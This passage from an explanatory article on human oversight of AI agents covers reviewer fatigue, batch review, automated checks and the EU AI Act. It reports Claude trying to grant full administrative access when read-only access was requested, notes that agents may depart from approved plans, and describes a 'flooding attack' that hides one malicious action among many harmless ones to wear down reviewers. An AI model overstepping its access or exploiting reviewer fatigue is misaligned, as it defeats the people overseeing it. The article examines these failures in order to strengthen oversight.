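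| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when escalating everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

This study is a simulation with no human reviewers, and Turan says the result follows from the fatigue curve he assumed. The percentages also depend on an unusual set of actions, many of which he chose because they were difficult. Of the 125 actions, 83 counted as dangerous, including some that only needed a person's approval. Dangerous actions make up a far smaller share of ordinary work.

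The model's least plausible assumption is that a fresh reviewer catches everything, since most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command even early in a session. If people are poor reviewers from the start, asking them less often will save time but may not make them much more careful. Yan's study supports this, because participants let more through when they saw fewer prompts. The model is still useful for comparing policies, and researchers could replace the assumed curve with one measured on real reviewers, as Turan proposes.

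He also used it to study a *flooding attack*, in which an attacker hides one malicious action among many harmless ones. With a capacity of 25, if the system escalates 88% of harmless actions, an attack that includes 50 of them has a 40% chance of success. If the system escalates only 26%, the attack needs about 100 to have any chance. These figures also come from the assumed curve, but any system whose reviewers tire could plausibly have this weakness.

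Turan credits the idea of a tiring reviewer to *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026). *Learning to defer* means training a system to decide which cases an AI should handle and which should go to a human expert. Most earlier methods assumed that the expert was equally reliable all day. One of them, which Turan also discusses, limited how many cases each expert received but gave each expert a constant error rate. As a warning about overload, Zhang and colleagues cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, when about 50 was typical.

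The FALCON system decides whether the expert or the AI should handle each case, based on how many cases the expert has already handled and how the choice will affect the rest of the session. It might give a difficult image to the expert in the morning but leave it with the AI late in the afternoon. The expert in the model warms up before tiring. In one version, the expert's accuracy starts at 90%, rises to 100% and eventually falls to 70%. Across four collections of images, FALCON made more accurate decisions than earlier methods when the expert handled the same share of the work.

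The experts here were also simulated, and their errors were random, so at any given level of tiredness they were as likely to be wrong about an easy image as a hard one. The AI could pass its hardest cases to someone who found them no harder than the others, which makes teamwork look better than it would with most real experts. The model also leaves out breaks within a session, although rest is probably the simplest remedy for fatigue.

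### Ways to use less attention, or use it better

An organisation can act on this without knowing exactly how quickly its reviewers tire. For example, it can have people review plans instead of single steps. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than permission prompts, which may mean that they think more carefully about plans. Mitchell and colleagues suggest a related method, *batch review*, in which the agent finishes a unit of work and then presents all the changes together. The parent might review the coming week's calendar once, on Sunday evening, and see that three separate changes have left no time for lunch on Tuesday.

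However, the agent may not stick to an approved plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated a coding agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. The weakness of batch review is that it comes after the work, which is fine for calendar entries the parent can move back but not for messages clients have already read.

That is a reason to reserve prompts for actions that are hard to undo. Users in a hurry tend to decide badly which actions need a prompt. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 nearly half of active command-line users had written their own rules for what Claude Code could run without asking. Many of these rules, such as permission to run any Python program, allowed practically anything. It would be safer for a developer or employer to set sensible defaults and let people adjust them. The assistant could then move internal meetings freely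 but ask before it cancels anything or writes to a client.

*Cognitive forcing* is meant to make people think more about each decision. The person might have to record their own choice before seeing the agent's, or answer a question such as "What assumption does this approval rest on?" In a 2021 experiment, Buçinca and colleagues found that such methods reduced overreliance on AI more than ordinary explanations did, but that people gave the lowest ratings to the versions that helped most. The experiment did not test people who approve an agent's actions all day. If every approval required a written reason, most people would soon start pasting in a standard one.

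Breaks, staff rotation and regular practice without AI come from older research on monitoring and automation. A break restored detection in Mackworth's experiment, and periods of manual work helped people keep their skills in the study by Volz and colleagues. Mitchell and colleagues recommend, but do not test, all three measures for people who oversee agents. An employer can schedule them in advance, so they do not depend on reviewers noticing their own fatigue. But each new reviewer has to find out what the agent has been doing, and very frequent rotation could reduce situation awareness more than it improves alertness. Rotation is also unavailable to someone who oversees an agent alone, like the parent.

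Employers could also watch for signs of fatigue, such as reviews getting faster while the approval rate stays the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that a measure people know about soon stops measuring what it should. For example, reviewers who know they are being timed can wait before clicking.

### Automated review

Another AI system can check the agent's actions without getting tired. This remedy has the most evidence from real use, though almost all of it comes from a company that sells it. The automated check in Claude Code did far better than Anthropic's testers. It looks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. When it blocks one, Claude usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking for manual approval.

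Anthropic also compared the automated check with manual approval in ordinary use. It studied sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from users who had agreed to the use of their data. A model scored how much harm each action did and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 2.4% of flagged sessions with the automated check and 6.3% of those with manual approval.

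This evidence is better than the testers' in one respect, because the users were doing their own work and had something to lose. But users chose which mode to work in, so those who approved actions manually may have had riskier tasks. Looking only at flagged sessions could also mislead. Suppose each mode had the same number of sessions and six cases of serious harm, but the safety systems flagged 100 manual sessions and 250 automated ones. The rates of serious harm among flagged sessions would be 6% and 2.4%, even though the modes were equally harmful. Anthropic did not publish the figures needed to rule this out.

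The check also makes mistakes. In tests with synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, it missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice seems right even though its testers did so badly, because someone who runs a company's database has more reason than the testers to read the command and a better chance of understanding it.

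Nearly everyone would want to avoid most of these dangers. In one case inside Anthropic, somebody asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. An automated reviewer can catch that by comparing the action with the request. Actions on which reasonable people disagree are much harder to review, because the reviewer has to apply somebody's values.

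People can disagree even about ordinary risk. Turan had a language model label his 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers. The cautious reviewer labeled 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one labeled 87 safe. These reviewers were imitations of people, but a company setting up an automated reviewer must also choose how cautious to make it, and that choice applies to every user who does not change the setting.

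One answer is for the agent to take its values from the person it serves. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (2023) suggests that if all the values in an agent's moral model come from people, its decisions are arguably under indirect human control. It adds that some would object that a machine is still making the moral decisions. The health professionals in the triage interviews would probably have agreed with that objection, since setting the values in advance did not make them feel in control.

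Their questionnaire also let each professional choose whether the agent should favour men or women when beds were short, and the agent would then have applied that preference to patients who had no say in it. Matching the overseer's values is not enough when a decision affects other people. For example, a reviewer for the parent's assistant could follow the parent's rules about early meetings, but not about lying to clients.

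### What the law expects of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and medical devices. A personal calendar assistant would not normally count. Under Article 14, the company that provides a high-risk system must design it so that the people overseeing it can

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
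- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it.

A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The EU adopted the Act in 2024, with Article 14 due to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. An organisation therefore has to check which date applies to its own type of system.

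The best-known criticism of such rules predates the Act. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that these rules assume abilities people mostly lack. Requiring overseers to catch an algorithm's errors does not protect anyone if they cannot do it reliably. Green thinks such a rule can even do harm by giving agencies a false sense of security. They can adopt a flawed algorithm because a person will check it, and then avoid accountability for the damage.

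Article 14 partly addresses this by naming automation bias. But people who know about a bias can still fall for it, and although the article requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, it sets no standard for how many errors they must catch. Mitchell and colleagues similarly complain that oversight rules in general barely address whether anyone could realistically meet them at every decision.

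The criticism applies most strongly to relying on a person to catch individual mistakes. Other parts of Article 14 can still help, such as a stop button or an overseer with real authority to respond when a patient or job applicant complains. Green proposes requiring agencies to show evidence that oversight works before they adopt an algorithm. Before relying on an AI system, a hospital could test whether its doctors catch planted errors. If they catch too few, it should add a different check or not use the system for those decisions.
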